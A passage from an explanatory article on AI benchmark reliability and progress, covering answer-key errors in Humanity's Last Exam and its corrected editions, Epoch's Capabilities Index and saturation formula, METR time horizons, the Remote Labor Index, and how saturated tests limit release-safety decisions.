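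Some of the mistakes were clear. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share the larger model should accept if the two models are identical. The old answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips introduce small rounding differences. The new answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the old one.

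The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the revision. "Changed questions" are those where the wording or the key changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
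| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of questions that changed, because scores on the unchanged questions should stay the same. The share is 26% (9.95/38.04) using GPT-5.2's gains and between 24% and 29% using the other models'. These figures are approximate because the paper's text and table differ by up to about 1 point on some of the gains. At 26%, roughly 560 of the 2,158 text-only questions that Phan and colleagues released would have changed.

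That is far fewer than the 1,832 questions that Zhai and colleagues either revised or classed as uncertain. Many of their revisions changed only the written solution, which is not used in marking, and they left the uncertain questions unchanged. The remaining 668 questions are therefore not the only sound ones in HLE.

The revision kept the models in the same order, apart from a tie, but brought their scores closer together, although the formula at the start of this section predicts the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 to 11.8 points. This happened because the weaker models did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right, but the overall scores imply that it got only about 24% of the rest. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two figures are nearly equal.

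The difficulty filter could have caused this. An easy question with a wrong key passes the filter, and once someone corrects the key, even a weaker model can answer it. Some of the uncertain questions probably still have wrong keys, which would lower scores on the rest of the test. But the use of models in the checking could have had the same effect. If experts saw the models' answers while choosing a new key, they may have favoured answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated model output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but this does not rule out that bias. A second set of repairs by experts who had not seen any model's answers would help to separate the two explanations.

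Alibaba also has a commercial interest, since it sells some of the models in the comparison. There is no obvious sign that it favoured them. Its Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, the third-smallest gain of the seven models.

Wrong keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the revision, and on the whole text-only set it fell from 45% to 36%. Some of the confident answers marked wrong under HLE's original key were probably right.

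If between 15% and 26% of HLE's questions are faulty, the maximum score is roughly 75% to 85%. The 26% figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes questions that needed only a correction to their notation. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 70% with tools may be much closer to the maximum than it looks.

### Which corrected editions are in use

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that had passed checks by both its AI tools and its human experts. It is useful for testing models in those subjects, but it cannot replace HLE, where mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. HLE-Verified covers every subject and labels each question as verified, revised or uncertain, so researchers can leave out the uncertain ones. HLE's organisers also planned HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep updating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence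 Benchmarking*, which describes how the company compares models, lists none of the three among its current or retired tests.

The company does use HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that HLE-Diamond would replace the original HLE in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, and models take it without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* calls it a refined and updated version of HLE and links to a copy under the Center for AI Safety's name.

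HLE-Diamond is less precise than the original HLE because it has 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. Two models scoring near 60% have to differ by about 4.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, compared with 2.7 points on the original. The questions are also public, so contamination is still possible. A model's score on HLE-Diamond is not directly comparable with its earlier score on HLE, because 27% of the questions include an image, about twice the share in the original.

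## What the speed of saturation says about AI progress

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and some do so within months. GPQA took about two years to saturate, while models could do many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its developers released it.

Short benchmark lifespans are partly a sign of fast progress, but a benchmark's lifespan also depends on how hard it is at launch and how much its questions vary in difficulty, and its makers choose both. HLE's difficulty filter ensured that scores would start near zero. If the best model had started at 60%, HLE would saturate sooner even if models improved at the same speed.

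### A formula for how long a benchmark lasts

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put AI models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens near 100% (or lower, if the answer key has errors). The curve is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer a few will soon answer most. A mix of easy and hard questions makes it shallower.

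Researchers observe only the scores, so they must estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They can do this because many models have taken more than one test. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score there, but it scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition. GPT-4o mini took both tests and scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the competition, which shows how much harder the second test is. A program adjusts all the estimates until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting capability estimates are 98 for Llama 2-7B, 126 for GPT-4o mini and 150 for GPT-5.

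A single link of this kind would be weak because 91% and 7% both fall on flat parts of the curve, where a small difference in score represents a large difference in capability. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also gives a benchmark's lifespan. To raise its score from 10% to 90%, a model has to gain 4.39/α points of capability. If the best models gain g points a year, that takes 4.39/(α × g) years. The table uses gains of 8 and 15 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's estimates for the periods before and after April 2024.

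| Slope | Yearly gain | Points from 10% to 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 11 | 0.7 |

A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty thus saturates about as fast at the old pace of progress as a broader one does at nearly double that pace. Knowing only that a test lasted a year and a half, one cannot tell whether progress sped up or the test had a narrow range of difficulty.

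Real slopes differ at least this much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, that is 2.3 years for WeirdML and less than a year for ARC-AGI.

### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

The ECI is better evidence than lifespans because it accounts for differences between tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimates that the score rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Those estimates make up a good part of the slower period, so the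 slower rate is less certain.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The timing matches only roughly, since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break.

Ho and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the leading models, with a slope that converts to about 13 ECI points a year. Such a line can fit reasonably well even if the pace changed partway through, so it does not rule out a speed-up.

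Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the question more carefully, on four measures of progress: the ECI, an index built from mathematics tests, another built from WeirdML's second version, and METR's time horizons. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated this. It also left out observations to see whether a different curve would predict best.

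A straight line fit the data clearly worse than curves that allowed for acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after a one-off jump. But several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI describes its procedure as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test. The results are good evidence that progress became faster, but weaker evidence for a particular date or rate.

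WeirdML showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up all lean towards mathematics and programming, and they overlap. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, for example, are part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. A program can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

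### The November 2026 revision

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI in November 2026. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026), the reasons were to better justify the uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The new method keeps the same S-shaped formula but finds a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value. The rates of 8 and 15 points a year come from the older method, so the revision neither confirms nor overturns them.

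Saturated tests cause a problem for the new method because, on its S-curve, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore treats 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It could matter because, with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% puts a model 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% puts it 46 points above. Other scores reduce this effect, but fewer of them are informative for the strongest models.

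Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 under the new method. This was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 a year earlier under the old method, so if scores from the two methods are comparable, the best score rose by roughly 20 points in a year.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of by its test score. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

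*METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

These figures fit the ECI closely. Ho and colleagues worked out a conversion between capability and time horizon, in which a gain of 8 ECI points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 6.7 months, and a gain of 15 points to 3.6 months. The agreement is partly expected, because they fitted the conversion to METR's earlier data, but it still suggests that the relationship between the two measures has held.

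Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure them are limited in length. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that METR's task set was nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only guesses of how long a person would need.

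METR's November update therefore added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's caution about extending results from mathematics and programming to other work, although Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

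Progress may have sped up further since. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the change, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

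In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation, arguing that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company may have doubled its pace once, when it began training reasoning models at large scale. That would explain the data without AI speeding up AI research, though the data for a single company are sparse. The argument would be much weaker if OpenAI's trend also became steeper a second time.

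### Whether the scale measures distance

All these growth rates depend on a point representing the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it does not. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. He compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100.

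A point on Epoch AI's scale has a fixed meaning only because of the curve Epoch chose. With a slope of 0.2, ten more points always multiply the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, which would take a model from 50% to 88%. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and change the curves to match, and the result would fit the same scores equally well but give a different growth rate.

A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor, so a pace that doubled on the old scale also doubles on the new one. But stretching can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, and Epoch AI's analysis could not rule out gentle curves. Lewis's objection therefore applies more to the size of the acceleration than to the ranking of models, which hardly depends on the scale.

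Lewis also doubts that the ECI and time horizons confirm each other. Developers know which abilities these tests measure and can train for them, so both may have risen for the same reason without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues found some signs of specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. They call this weak evidence, and it concerns differences between companies, not whether the whole field has trained for tests. On GSM1k, the leading models' skill carried over to new problems, but those problems were designed to be similar to the old ones.

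*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, which hides less than using one scale. It places the best models in mid-2026 near skilled generalists on agentic work but still behind human experts on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### From test scores to paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built HLE, also created the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI can do work that people pay for. It uses real freelance projects, most of which involve images, video or other media. Human graders judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as one that the customer had accepted from a freelancer.

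In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By then GPT-5 could answer a quarter of HLE's questions without tools, so exam scores were a poor guide to this kind of work. By November 2026 the best result on the index was 41.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

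The gap was real, but much of it closed in about a year. If the scores follow the same S-curve as other benchmarks, going from 10% to 90% at this pace would take around a year and a half, which is an ordinary lifespan for a benchmark. But two results are not much to base a forecast on. A score of 41.3% still means the AI's work fell short on most projects, and these projects have a written brief and a clear end, unlike many jobs.

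*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizons Naam derives from the ECI are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting ECI scores to time horizons, since extending a fitted curve to much stronger models can produce large errors. But a gap of more than 30 times is too large to ignore, and it fits METR's finding that models are weaker where success is hard to check. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the trend predicted between June and October 2026, though this covers only four months at one company.

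### Are benchmarks doomed?

In 2026, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, discussed this question on the organisation's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. The host presented the pessimists' argument that a hard benchmark can cost millions of dollars and take months to build, but models may saturate it within a year or two, or even before its release.

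Burnham replied that a saturated benchmark is not a problem, because even one that models solve completely on the day of its release turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. He recommends trying a few sample tasks first, so that developers can drop or redesign a benchmark before spending much on it. Adamczewski expects the value of good tests to rise along with their cost, because knowing what AI systems can do matters more when those systems are powerful. He also guessed that AI tools made his own work on benchmarks about twice as fast, but admitted that people are bad at estimating this.

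They disagreed more about what high scores mean. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected a model scoring 50% on GPQA to have a much larger effect on the economy than such models did. He suspects that the complexity of long real-world tasks is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham thinks people expected too much. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but GPQA never tested whether the model could do a scientist's job.

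Burnham is right that saturation is itself a finding, and old tests remain useful for weaker models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists GSM8K and MMLU among the index's benchmarks. But a saturated test does not help someone choose between two leading models or learn how far the best one's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

### Risk decisions

That limit matters most when developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a laboratory task is an easier version of something dangerous. If a model fails it after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, the model probably cannot do the dangerous version either. Once every new model passes, developers can no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous capability. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because the real task may be much harder. Developers then have to find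 a harder test or add safeguards as if the model had the capability.

Even before a test is fully saturated, its results can be too uncertain for a developer to tell whether a model has reached a safety threshold. If a safety policy required stronger protections at a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer could not have told from METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that level.

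Indexes that combine several benchmarks help in part. Anthropic used one based on Ho and colleagues' method when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which would give some warning if AI began to speed up its own development. But Epoch AI assumed a single abrupt change in pace, and real changes may be more gradual. The index also needs tests that the newest models have not saturated. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would not get an ECI score.
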